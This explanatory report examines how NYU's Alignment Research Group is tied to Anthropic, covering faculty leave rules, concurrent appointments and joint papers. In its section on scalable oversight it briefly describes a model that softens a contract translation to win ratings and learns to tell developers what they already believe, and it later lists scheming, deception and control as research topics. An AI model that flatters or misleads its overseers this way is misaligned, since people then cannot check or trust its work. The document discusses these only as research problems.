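# NYU's Alignment Research Group and Anthropic: faculty leave, joint papers and where its researchers went

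## The NYU group, Anthropic and the research they share

The NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG) consists of researchers at New York University who run experiments with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to study the longer-term risks of highly capable AI. Samuel Bowman, a professor of data science, linguistics and computer science, started it in 2022. That year he also began working at Anthropic, which trains and sells language models, and in 2026 he was still on leave from the university.

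Some people conclude that an arrangement like this gave university researchers access to things they needed and could not get on campus, such as unreleased models or large computing resources. Others conclude that it took away the group's independence, its freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without an interested party's influence. Judging either claim requires a record of who worked where and when.

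### Anthropic at the end of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier company, one of the few that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

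Anthropic's legal form is unusual for a company of its size. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects directors who will together form a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running the company, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic now has public investors and a commercial interest in how safe people think its models are.

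Anthropic also does a fair amount of its own safety research. Bowman at one time described his job there as leading a research division devoted to technical AI safety.

### Alignment and scalable oversight

The research that the two institutions share is called alignment. Bowman explained the term in a February 2023 interview with Potts, a Stanford linguist who had co-supervised his doctorate (Potts, 2023, *Podcast episode*). Bowman divided the work of building a capable AI system into capabilities work, which teaches the model how language and the world work, and alignment, which communicates to the model what its developers want it to do. His example was BERT, an older language model. Pre-training on a mass of text teaches BERT English. Fine-tuning it afterwards to judge whether one sentence follows from another mostly teaches it what the three possible labels mean.

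Potts objected that if that was all alignment meant, it seemed a confusing brand name for something everyone in the field already did, and it left open whose wishes the system should follow. Bowman conceded some of this. He thought the concept was most useful for thinking about future systems that are fully capable of a task and still don't do it. The question of whose wishes to follow usually falls to a neighbouring field, AI governance, but Bowman was not sure he completely agreed with that division of labour.

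Much of ARG's early agenda concerned scalable oversight, the part of alignment that deals with supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where they may know or do more than the supervisor. Suppose a shop owner asks a model to translate a supplier's contract from Japanese, which the owner cannot read. If the translation is fluent but softens a penalty clause, the owner won't notice the change and may well give the translation a top rating. Developers train models partly on ratings like this, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a model can learn to please people who can't check its work. Bowman expected the problem to grow as models became more capable. He thought a 2022 model trained this way to be truthful would, roughly, try to tell the truth, but a model that understood its own situation well enough might learn to tell its developers whatever they already believed.

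Sandwiching is a way to study this problem experimentally before models surpass even experts. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the unreliable model without expert help, and experts then grade the results. In the contract example, the experts would be professional translators.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can pick the right answer even when they couldn't work it out alone. The method fails if the more skilful arguer wins regardless of which answer is right.

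Both methods require a model with more knowledge than the people supervising it. A university group that could use only small or outdated models would have trouble testing either method properly, and the argument about access starts from this problem.

### How the group began

By May 2022, Bowman was recruiting for a research centre he was setting up at NYU, inspired by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to do experimental alignment work, mainly on large language models. He told applicants that he would hold a visiting position at Anthropic over the coming year, so he would be a less hands-on mentor than in later years and wanted first hires who could work fairly independently. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided the initial funding for a debate-inspired project on which the NYU researchers already had some very early results.

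The group launched publicly with an essay by Bowman on NYU's website, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language). He wrote it after June 2022 and before late February 2023, probably in the second half of 2022, since he had already spent time at Anthropic on sabbatical and referred to the next round of PhD admissions as still to come. The group's name took some time to come into common use. In December 2022 Bowman replied to a proposal that still called the NYU group "planned", though he spoke of "my lab" and said it was not short of talent or outside support for the time being.

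Bowman's case for the group started from the field's fast, haphazard progress. Models had reached human level on most of the benchmarks that researchers had trusted in 2018 or 2019. Much of this progress was unplanned. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for step-by-step reasoning, for example, but the model turned out to be good at it. Bowman thought another decade or so at the same rate could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. In his view, it would then be enough for serious danger if systems were sufficiently competent and people could not audit or supervise their reasoning.

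Bowman saw two possible responses. The world could stop all research leading towards powerful AI, but that would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance, and he was not sure it was desirable. Or it could try to build and deploy such systems responsibly, which would require techniques for aligning them, the use of those techniques by every group able to build the systems, and some way of governing the operators. He preferred the second and chose to work on alignment techniques because many of the open problems looked like NLP research. He estimated that a couple of hundred people were then working on safety, with funding equal to about 0.1% of what was being spent on faster AI progress. He also complained that academics often judged language models by older systems, or by ones small enough to run on a university cluster.

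The research agenda was exploratory, and Bowman expected it to change. It had five strands:

- Strategies inspired by debate and related proposals, which use an AI system's own abilities, even unreliable ones, to help people supervise it on hard problems. Bowman considered these among the best-vetted ideas in alignment, yet researchers had done little to test them.
- Sandwiching experiments.
- Generalisation. If researchers train a model hard to be truthful on simple questions, will it also be truthful on difficult ones?
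- Stated reasoning. A model can write out its steps before answering, and the group wanted to know how far those steps can diverge from what the model actually does, and whether training can narrow the gap.
- Better ways of finding out, and telling others, how hard alignment is likely to be. This might include benchmarks and competitions, such as the Inverse Scaling Prize that several members had already helped with.

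Scalable oversight soon became a main focus. In the NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, a job advertisement with a main deadline of 1 March 2023, Bowman wrote that he expected the new researcher's projects to generally involve scalable oversight or related problems.

About a dozen researchers signed on at the start. In his launch essay at NYU, Bowman grouped them as a collaborating principal investigator (a professor who leads research projects), an outside adviser, research scientists and PhD students, and warned that not all of them would endorse everything in it. Four years later, NYU (2026) named Bowman and two assistant professors of computer science and data science, He He and Mengye Ren, as the group's leaders. On his personal website, Bowman dates his leadership to 2022–24, so the two accounts conflict on whether he still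 runs the group.

The NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG) is also more loosely organized than the word "group" suggests. Bowman wrote in the launch essay that university labs are mostly labels for clusters of people inside existing departments, and that he meant this one to signal commitment to certain research directions. ARG overlaps with several other NYU units, including the Center for Data Science and the Department of Linguistics, and refers questions about its funding to individual researchers' web pages. Whether ARG was independent of Anthropic therefore depends on particular professors, staff and students.

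### Early funding

Open Philanthropy, which funds causes ranging from farm animal welfare to the risks of advanced AI, recommended a set of grants in April 2022 for alignment projects that work with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $14,459,002. A later record of the same title from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025.

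The money went to about two dozen recipients at universities in North America and elsewhere, so neither figure is ARG's budget. Two of the recipients were at NYU: Bowman, for techniques to improve human feedback, and He He, for work on truthful and honest AI. Neither funder breaks the total down by recipient.

In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 over three years for a project under Bowman to develop a dataset and methods for alignment research on language models. The recipient was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, not NYU, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*, and the $40,000 is the amount after an update in April 2024. None of the grants that Open Philanthropy lists as going directly to NYU names Bowman or ARG. The only one for AI risk, $2,077,350, paid for a benchmark of language models' cybersecurity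 skills.

Bowman has also credited the US National Science Foundation and Google with money for data collection, but he does not mention Anthropic as a funder. As far as these records go, the company's first link with the group was through the working time of the group's founder, not through a grant. This limits what critics can say about the early period, but most of the concern remains, because a founder's time and attention may shape a small research group more than a modest grant would.

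### A tie from the start

Bowman announced his position at Anthropic while he was still hiring the group's first members, and his leave from NYU began that summer. ARG's founder has therefore had a connection to the company for as long as the group has existed, so the connection's effect is hard to measure because there is no earlier period to compare with. The closest substitute is an older statement of Bowman's interests, in which much of ARG's agenda is recognisable. While still an assistant professor, he described his NYU researchers as working on benchmarks, data collection, human feedback and empirical analysis, and himself as interested in harms that might become more serious as models became more capable.

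Close ties to the companies were also part of the plan. Bowman told Potts that he wanted to build ties with the people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a few small nonprofits who call their work alignment research, and also with mainstream NLP and researchers on the responsible use of AI.

"Tie" here covers several kinds of connection, each with its own kind of evidence. A professor on leave keeps the university post but not its duties. A professor with a concurrent post works for a company while still teaching and supervising at the university. A joint paper lists both NYU and Anthropic in its affiliation line, which gives the authors' institutions under the title. A placement is the first job a student or postdoc takes after leaving the group, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

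## Samuel Bowman's leave from NYU

Bowman joined the NYU faculty in 2016, straight after his doctorate, and went on leave in summer 2022. He was still on leave in September 2026.

The length of Bowman's leave matters to both arguments about ARG. A professor who visits a company for a year can bring contacts and practical knowledge back to campus. One who manages researchers there for several years keeps a university title but has lasting responsibilities to the company and less time for students.

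### What a leave is

NYU's 2014 guide for administrators, *Place Employee on Leave*, defines leave as an authorised absence that guarantees "the continuity of employment and benefits". Postdocs and adjunct teachers were not eligible for leave in the personnel system it covers, so a postdoc who went to a company would normally have had to give up the NYU job.

NYU's Faculty of Arts and Science, which includes the linguistics department, records leave with pay, with partial pay and without pay as separate types, so you can't tell who pays someone just from knowing they are on leave.

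Other arrangements can look much the same from outside. The table below describes sabbaticals and unpaid leave according to NYU's *Faculty Handbook* (2016), and the other arrangements according to ordinary usage.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Duties at the university | What the professor can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid leave | The outside employer, if there is one | Stop for an agreed period | The same post, including tenure |
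| Sabbatical | The university: at NYU, three-quarters of salary for a year or full salary for one semester | Teaching stops, but the professor does research and reports on it afterwards | The same post |
| Visiting position | The host, the home university or both | Depend on what the home university has agreed | The home post, if the professor took leave from it |
| Secondment | Usually the home employer, which the host may reimburse | The home employer assigns the professor to the host | The same post, under an agreement between the two employers |
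| Resignation | The new employer | End for good | Nothing, unless the university hires them again |

Bowman could be a visitor at Anthropic and on leave from NYU at the same time, because "visiting" describes a person's standing at the host and "leave" their standing at their home institution. NYU counts people on leave from another institution or company among its visiting faculty. A secondment would be a closer tie than either, because the university would be lending its employee to the company, but Bowman doesn't mention one on any of his pages.

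Sabbaticals have stricter conditions than other leaves. NYU grants them to tenured professors who have completed six years of full-time service, and professors must generally wait another six years before the next one. NYU does not grant sabbaticals for regular paid employment elsewhere. An outside sponsor may supplement the reduced pay to fund research, but only up to the professor's full salary. These rules come from a ten-year-old edition of the handbook, but at least the ban on outside employment still seems to apply. *Sabbatical Leave Policies and Procedures*, from another NYU school, Steinhardt, includes the same ban and lists deadlines for autumn 2026.

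### From a visiting year to a long-term leave

The earliest record of Bowman's leave is a May 2022 recruitment notice, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, which mentions his visiting position at Anthropic. He gave no end date, but he expected to be a more hands-on mentor in later years, so he probably planned to be away for about a year.

In the podcast of 22 February 2023, Potts introduced Bowman as "on sabbatical now at Anthropic". Princeton's *AI Safety* event listing for Bowman's talk on 7 February described him as a professor of the NYU group and Anthropic. David Rein, then a researcher in the group, spoke at the same event about scalable oversight.

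NYU has not published what type of leave Bowman took, so it is unclear whether it was a sabbatical under the university's rules. The timing fits, since he had just reached six years of service and the order of the news items on his NYU page suggests that he received tenure shortly before he launched the group. The ban on regular employment fits less well, although a visiting research position may not have counted. Academics also use "sabbatical" loosely for any year away, so the word by itself is not evidence that anyone broke a rule.

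NYU generally limits sabbaticals to one academic year, so a sabbatical could account for only the first part of Bowman's leave. From autumn 2023 he must have been on some other kind of leave, unless NYU made an exception.

On his NYU page, Bowman called it a "research leave" and gave the dates as "Summer 2022–?". Lower down, he described an extended leave lasting "through at least 2025". The page was still online in November 2025, but the text is probably much older, since its latest news item is a 2023 survey paper on language models. If so, by around the middle of that period he expected to be away for at least three years.

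NYU's Center for Data Science gave an earlier date, listing Bowman as on leave "through at least Spring 2025". It had not changed the entry by September 2026. The words "at least" keep the entry from being false, but a student reading it then could not tell whether he was coming back.

In November 2025, Bowman's personal site no longer gave dates for his leave. He wrote that he was "officially" an associate professor at NYU but on "long-term leave". The most recent wording is in *Samuel Bowman*, a profile that the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, had online in September 2026. It is in the first person and closely follows his personal site, so Bowman probably wrote it, perhaps some time earlier. It also describes a long-term leave, but introduces his old NYU labs with "When I was active at NYU".

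Bowman's announced plan in 2022 was to visit Anthropic and then supervise the group more closely, and his leave became open-ended later. This counts against the idea that he set up ARG while publicly planning to run it from Anthropic for years. The group still had to work with a mostly absent founder for longer than its first recruits had reason to expect.

### Bowman's work at Anthropic

Bowman's role at Anthropic quickly grew beyond that of a visitor. On the NYU page, he reported spending most of his time leading an Anthropic research group on language model alignment and evaluation. By March 2025, he wrote on his personal site that he led a research division. By that November, he wrote only that he worked on technical AI safety at Anthropic.

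A profile from March 2026 is more specific. It comes from MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. According to it, Bowman led a research group at Anthropic on AI alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. Welfare in this sense concerns whether AI systems might have interests that people ought to take into account. The profile also lists the topics he mentored:

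- Control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour.
- Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Scheming and deception by AI systems.

These descriptions establish that Bowman managed research at Anthropic for most of his leave, but the change from "group" to "division" and back to "group" doesn't show that he was promoted and then demoted. Bowman or a host organisation wrote the short descriptions for different readers, and Anthropic may use the words loosely. The NYU page and the MATS profile both give his formal title as member of technical staff, which AI companies use for researchers and engineers of very different seniority.

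Bowman was one of the people leading alignment research at Anthropic, so the company's whole programme should not be attributed to him. A news report, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, described him as "a leader on the alignment team". The new recruit in the story was to work under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May 2024 over concerns about its safety culture.

The overlap in subject between Bowman's two jobs is more important for ARG than his exact title. He described his NYU group as studying language models with a focus on alignment and evaluation, and described his work at Anthropic in almost the same words. Because he was working on the same problems in both places, knowledge could pass easily to the NYU researchers he advised. It would also be hard for an outsider to tell whether a question ARG took up had come from NYU or Anthropic.

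### What continued at NYU

Bowman continued some of his duties at first, although his leave released him from them. He wrote on the NYU page that he was still advising research at the university but not accepting new students. He kept his associate professorship, tenure and NYU email address.

Bowman was also still hiring in the first year. In the job advertisement with the March 2023 deadline, the NYU Alignment Research Group announced that he planned to hire at least one postdoc or research scientist, to start between March and September. The person would lead or oversee joint projects and develop a research agenda with help from more junior researchers. A group whose professor is mostly away needs someone else to do roughly this work, though the advertisement does not give that as the reason for the post.

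In an FAQ on his NYU pages, Bowman later told applicants that he was not recruiting research students, visitors or staff for 2023–24 or 2024–25, and directed them to the other faculty and senior researchers in ARG. With no new students, his part in the group was likely to shrink as his existing ones finished, even if he never formally withdrew.

It is less clear when Bowman stopped leading ARG, because his own dates of 2022–24 conflict with NYU's notice from July 2026. The version of his personal site from no later than March 2025 still described him as one of the group's principal investigators. His dates are the better evidence of how he saw his own role, and the phrase "when I was active" is consistent with them. By those dates, he led ARG while working at Anthropic for about two years, from 2022 to 2024.

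In the list of questions on the NYU page, Bowman also said that he generally couldn't answer requests about Anthropic through his university address. He usually couldn't advise job candidates before their interviews, and would refer only people he had worked with directly for several months.

This is a sensible precaution, since a student who writes to a professor's university address shouldn't have to wonder whether they are writing to a recruiter. But it is quite limited, because it covers only correspondence with strangers, and the researchers most likely to meet the condition for a referral include the ones Bowman had supervised at NYU. The two roles were less separate outside the university, where he gave his NYU address as his contact on a site that began with his job at Anthropic.

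Tenure is the most valuable thing Bowman kept while on leave. NYU can dismiss a tenured professor only for adequate cause, in a financial emergency or when it closes a considerable part of the university. Someone in his position can therefore leave Anthropic and still have a secure job, which most of its employees cannot. This gives some support to the view that long leaves protect researchers' independence, because people are freer to disagree when they have a secure job to return to. But doctoral students and postdocs who hope for a job at Anthropic have no similar protection.

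### NYU's rules on long leaves

NYU normally limits full-time faculty to an average of one day a week of outside work during the semester, which would rule out leading a research group at a company. Bowman needed leave to do that, and the 2016 handbook gives university officials wide discretion to grant it.

According to the handbook, the office of the provost, NYU's chief academic officer, must approve any leave of more than seven days. A dean may grant unpaid personal leave "for a variety of reasons". The handbook's examples are family matters, such as caring for a sick child or parent. Personal leave can last one or more full semesters. The handbook's section on leave sets no maximum length and has no rule about renewal.

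The one firm prohibition is that NYU may not grant leave to a professor who has accepted a tenured appointment elsewhere. This stops people from holding permanent posts at two universities at once, and it made sense when a professor's most likely alternative was another university. But companies don't offer tenure, so the rule doesn't apply to a professor who takes a senior, open-ended job at one.

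More recent instructions from NYU's Faculty of Arts and Science, *To Apply for Sabbatical/Goddard Leave/Personal Leave without Pay/Global Appointment*, set a deadline of 31 October 2025 for professors requesting leave in the 2026–27 academic year. The department chair and a divisional dean decide on each request, and sabbaticals also go to the provost. The Faculty has separate guidance for "Leave Without Pay for Professional Activities", which sounds like the closest match for work at a company.

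If Bowman's leave went through this procedure, someone at NYU probably had to approve it several times. But a dean might have agreed to several years at once, and another part of the university may have handled his requests, since he has held appointments in data science and computer science as well as linguistics. Even if his own page has a question mark for the end date, NYU probably had one on file, because its 2014 guide requires the administrator who records a leave to enter an estimated last day.

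NYU has not published what type of leave Bowman had in any year, who approved it, whether the university paid any of his salary at the start, when it expects him back, or whether the leave had conditions. Any conditions would be the most useful detail to know, because they can directly address the worries about independence. For instance, a university could ask a professor to hand over the supervision of students or to stay out of the group's hiring decisions. Bowman did stop taking students and staff, but he announced this as his own practice, and it may or may not have been a condition of the leave.

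Under the published rules, a leave of more than four years is unusually long but not clearly prohibited. It would take documents that are not public to show that NYU bent its rules for Anthropic, or that it weighed the interests of ARG's students before agreeing to the leave.

### Stricter limits at other universities

Some other American universities set a maximum length for unpaid leave instead of letting a dean decide. Harvard's *Tenured Faculty Sabbatical*, a page from its school of public health, gives the university's policy as one year of unpaid leave, renewable once, with no extension beyond two years. Rutgers' *Outside Employment Request and Approval Form* (2015), for professors who want to take professional jobs elsewhere during unpaid leave, also sets a limit of two consecutive years, but the chair and dean may not unreasonably withhold their approval.

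Tulane is stricter. Under its *Leaves of Absence*, leave for employment elsewhere ordinarily lasts no more than a year, and the university expects the professor to return for at least one full year of service. NYU's 2016 handbook asks for a report after a sabbatical, but its section on unpaid leave has no similar requirement to return.

Under the Harvard or Rutgers rule, Bowman would have had to return or resign by summer 2024. Either choice would have made ARG's position simpler. If he had returned, the group would have had a full-time founder with two years of recent experience inside a frontier company, the outcome that supporters of such leaves usually hope for. If he had resigned, ARG would have carried on under professors whose main job was at NYU, and there would have been no question about which employer its founder was working for.

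But a limit on leave may push a professor to resign from the university, and students partway through their doctorates then lose an adviser who might have kept helping them from the company. Bowman's continued advising is the best argument for NYU's more flexible approach. That argument is strongest for about the first two years, when he was still leading ARG, and weakens as his active work at the university ends.

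## Working for Anthropic while teaching at NYU

Unlike a professor on leave, one who works for a company while teaching still lectures, grades exams and supervises doctoral theses. Students should therefore lose less of the professor's time, but the person who grades and advises them also has an employer with its own interest in their field.

The clearest case linking NYU with Anthropic is Pavel Izmailov, an assistant professor at NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school.

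### Pavel Izmailov's two jobs

Izmailov has a doctorate in computer science from NYU, according to his NYU Tandon faculty profile, *Pavel Izmailov*. He later worked at OpenAI, where he contributed to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. He was also on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems more capable than people.

One of his projects there was close to ARG's work on scalable oversight. It tested whether a model would learn what less capable supervisors meant or copy their mistakes. Superhuman models did not exist yet, so the researchers had GPT-2, a small and outdated model, supervise the much stronger GPT-4. NYU Tandon described the results as mixed but promising when it welcomed him to the faculty.

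Izmailov had moved to Anthropic by spring 2025. In his speaker biography for a workshop that year (Izmailov, 2025, *Keynote 6*), he introduced himself as a researcher at the company who would join NYU in the autumn. He kept the Anthropic job after he arrived. In February 2026, he described himself on his website as both an NYU professor and a researcher at Anthropic, and listed a machine learning course that he taught in autumn 2025 and again in spring 2026. The host of *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, also introduced him with both titles that January.

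Izmailov reports contributing to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, so he has worked on the models Anthropic sells as well as on safety research. He did this work before his professorship began in autumn 2025, since Anthropic had already released both models by then. He has not said publicly what he did for the company while teaching. It could have been either kind of work, since his research interests range from reinforcement learning to alignment.

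The public record of his two jobs stops in February 2026. He may still have held both at the end of the year. He hasn't published how he divides his time between them.

NYU's pages are less informative than Izmailov's own, and a student who checked only the university's would not learn that he worked for an AI company while teaching. NYU Tandon wrote in its welcome announcement that he "has worked at" OpenAI and Anthropic, which a reader could easily take to mean that both jobs were over. His faculty profile omits Anthropic.

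Izmailov is an example of how NYU and Anthropic can share a professor, but his link to ARG is weak. He names CILVR, an NYU machine learning lab, as his group, and NYU does not list him among ARG's leaders. Bowman wrote in his Foresight Institute profile that he was also in CILVR when he was active at NYU, but by his own dates he had stopped leading ARG before Izmailov joined the faculty. Their membership in the same lab at different times is not evidence that they worked together there.

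### NYU's limits on outside work

The main rules are in NYU's (2012) university-wide policy on conflicts of commitment and conflicts of interest. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work competes for the time a professor owes the university, and a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Some details may have changed since 2012, but the policy was still in use in July 2025. At that time, NYU's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World (ISAW) required its faculty to file a yearly disclosure form under the policy, according to ISAW's *Academic Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*.

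The one-day-a-week limit on outside work applies to full-time professors during semesters and any summer months for which NYU pays them. They also may not manage people or projects at an outside organisation. Exceptions to either rule are rare and usually temporary, and the school's dean and the provost must both approve them in writing beforehand. Part-time faculty have much more freedom and may take outside jobs that create no conflict of interest and don't interfere with their duties.

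Under the summer provision, a full-time professor without summer pay from NYU could work for a company one day a week from September to May and five days a week from June to August. The professor could therefore work there about 104 days a year, or 40% of a full working year, without needing an exception. NYU Langone Health's *Policy on Faculty Conflicts of Commitment and Conflicts of Interest*, in force since July 2026, limits the medical centre's full-time faculty to 50 days of outside work a year, but it does not cover the engineering school.

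If Izmailov had an ordinary full-time appointment, he could normally have worked about one day a week for Anthropic during the semesters he taught. With a part-time appointment or a written exception, he could have worked there much more. NYU has not published which applied.

Samsa (2020), writing about conflicts of commitment in general, proposed that institutions should worry when a professor's outside work takes enough time, or pays enough, to create a dual loyalty. NYU doesn't limit outside pay, but it requires professors to report it.

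Every full-time professor submits a disclosure form to the dean each year. Professors must also report a possible conflict when it comes up, or beforehand if possible. Before starting a research project, they must report any job or financial interest that the project could affect. Any ownership stake in a privately held company counts. For a listed company, shares and the past year's pay generally count once they exceed $5,000 together. The listed-company rule has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026, but this makes little difference to professors who work there, because they must report a relevant job anyway.

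The dean can then permit the conflict, forbid it or attach conditions, known as a management plan. NYU might appoint someone to monitor the project, require the professor to mention the company job in publications, or keep the professor out of certain decisions. The plan must be in writing, but NYU does not routinely publish it, so outsiders, and perhaps the professor's own students, usually can't tell whether there is one.

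### A doctoral project that helps the company

Suppose a professor works one day a week for a company that sells language models. A doctoral student needs a thesis topic, and the professor suggests testing whether one model can reliably catch another that hides flaws in computer code. The company would like to know the answer, and so would many people outside it. Under NYU's rules, the project would go roughly like this:

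1. Before the project exists, the professor has to tell the university in writing about the company job, including its nature, length and pay. The professor must also tell the company about NYU's rules on inventions before starting any paid work.
2. When suggesting the topic, the professor may not steer university research towards the company's private interests without disclosure and permission. Advice to students must be independent of the professor's commercial interests. A topic can still be useful to the company, but the professor should be open with the student about working there.
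3. Before the research begins, the professor files a disclosure for this particular project. If the dean finds a financial conflict that could significantly affect the research, work can't start until a management plan is in place.
4. If the company offers to pay for the research, the professor needs a further review and approval, because the same company would be funding the professor's lab and paying the professor. The student should be able to find out where the money comes from.
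5. During the project, the professor may not use the student for any task connected with the company job, or give the company access to the project's results. NYU lists sharing unpublished data with a company during a consulting job as an example of a conflict.
6. When the results are ready, the professor has to see that they come out openly and promptly, even if the company's own safeguards did badly in the tests.
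7. If the work leads to an invention that NYU's patent policy covers, the professor and student must disclose it and assign it to the university. An employment contract with the company may claim the same invention, so NYU encourages professors to have its rights recognised in their consulting agreements.

The dean and provost can approve exceptions to many of these restrictions in advance.

The choice of topic is the hardest step to police. Funding leaves contracts and shared data may leave files, but a professor can suggest a topic in a five-minute conversation. In alignment research especially, a question that is useful to Anthropic is often a good question for others too, so even an honest professor may find it hard to say whose interests a project serves. NYU gives professors the first responsibility for noticing their own conflicts of interest. The student is also well placed to notice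 them, but depends on the professor for a degree and a reference.

### Facebook and NYU

NYU had allowed such arrangements for years before Anthropic existed. In late 2013 Facebook chose Yann LeCun, an NYU computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, to direct its new AI laboratory. The NYU Center for Data Science announced that he would stay at the university part-time to teach and do research, but would step down as the centre's director.

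Facebook later made this arrangement a general model, called dual affiliation. In a post for Facebook AI Research (2018), LeCun wrote that he and Rob Fergus both split their time between the company and NYU, and that colleagues did the same at universities from Montréal to Tel Aviv. He argued that they could keep teaching and advising students, much as professors of medicine, law and business combine university posts with professional practice. Facebook was also giving millions of dollars to the universities it hired from and planned to support doctoral students, some of whom would work under their own professors on topics that interested the company. This resembles the thesis project above, except that the company's interest is explicit from the start.

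Dual affiliation led to a public dispute in 2018. Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that it harmed students and held back both research and innovation. LeCun was spending 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). That is the reverse of the split NYU normally expects of full-time professors, and he could probably do it because he was part-time at NYU.

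When Facebook was accused of emptying universities, LeCun told reporters, including GeekWire, that it took only one or two people from each and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. Jitendra Malik, another Berkeley professor, spent most of his time at Facebook but still advised students. He told Axios that researchers there could set their own agendas and publish results that reflected poorly on the company.

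Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that professors split their time equally between their university and a company. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reports that Germany's Max Planck Society refused all joint appointments because its president wanted it to follow its own ethics rules. The critics Axios interviewed wanted companies to fund university chairs, fellowships and grants instead. Professors would then not have to divide their time, but they would still depend on company money.

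LeCun's arrangement lasted about twelve years. He left Meta, formerly Facebook, in November 2025, according to DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*.

Other NYU professors have similar ties. Sydney Levine, an assistant professor of psychology, is also a part-time visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Like Izmailov, she holds both posts at once, and her work on moral judgement and AI safety is in a field close to ARG's.

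Julia Kempe said on her NYU page in August 2026 that she was on leave from the university and was director of research at AmiLabs, where she works on world modelling (teaching AI systems to predict how their surroundings behave). She had earlier been a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Unlike Bowman, she was still addressing prospective doctoral students while on leave, telling applicants for autumn 2027 that her interests were moving from reasoning in language models to several other topics, including world modelling.

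The research she offers to supervise has moved in the same direction as her company job. It isn't clear which came first, since people often take jobs because their interests have already changed. She has announced the shift, so students can at least consider it before they choose an adviser. NYU asks for this kind of openness in its policy.

### What students gain and what they risk

When a professor works at a company while teaching, students can benefit from what the professor learns there in the same semester, rather than waiting what may be years for the professor to return from leave. Izmailov's machine learning students had a lecturer who had recently worked on some of the most capable models in the world, and very few people with that experience teach at universities. If NYU had made him choose between the two jobs, it might not have been able to hire him.

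There is also some evidence that working with companies leads to more influential research. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked with university and company teams at the same time. At the top AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of the gap arose because companies hire strong researchers. To allow for this, Yue compared papers the same person wrote with each team and found that company involvement was still associated with 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method. The effect was larger at companies with more resources, which fits the idea that computing power, data and engineers make better research possible.

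This supports the case for concurrent posts, but less strongly than it first appears to. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and a famous company can attract attention more easily. Also, the gain was in papers that professors wrote with their company teams, so a doctoral student on campus without access to the company's resources may not share in it.

Yue also found that company involvement made the same researchers more likely to work on topics close to the companies' business, such as language processing, and less likely to apply AI to problems in medicine, biochemistry or physics. This may be a fair exchange for a professor, who chose the job, but their students did not choose it and may not realise that it has affected the topics on offer.

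Company ties can also make people more careful about what they say. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, admitted to Matthews that he would avoid criticising a company in public over a minor frustration because it was usually part of a bigger relationship, though he said he would speak up about something really bad. Murray Shanahan, who worked at both DeepMind and Imperial College London, had worried about losing his freedom to speak but reported no problems after a year. Neither remark shows how common the problem is, but Moore's is stronger evidence because he was admitting something awkward about his own position.

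Working for Anthropic while at NYU is easier to justify for someone teaching a course than for someone supervising a thesis. A machine learning course covers mostly standard material, and Anthropic has little stake in students' exam results. A doctoral student depends for years on one adviser for research topics, help with publishing and introductions to employers, which may include the company where the adviser also works. NYU could reduce the risk with little effort by naming current outside employers on its faculty profiles and showing students any conflict-of-interest management plan that affects their work.

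## Papers written across the two institutions

Researchers at NYU and Anthropic have also published together. Their joint papers are the easiest part of the connection to check because anyone can read the listed affiliations, although authors with two posts choose how to list theirs.

The same research can count as a joint paper or not, depending on which affiliations are listed. For example, a doctoral student at NYU might test an OpenAI model, pay for the experiment from a government grant and get comments from an adviser on leave at Anthropic. The paper is joint if the adviser lists both institutions, but not if the adviser lists only NYU.

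### Four tests of a joint paper

To find out how much each institution contributed, it helps to apply four tests:

- Affiliation line: which institutions the authors list. Nearly every paper has one.
- Work: who had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Some papers include a statement of contributions, which the authors write themselves.
- Models and computing: whose AI systems and machines the researchers used. If they buy access to a model through its developer's public interface (an API), the developer is just a supplier. If they use a model that nobody outside the company has, the company is closer to a partner.
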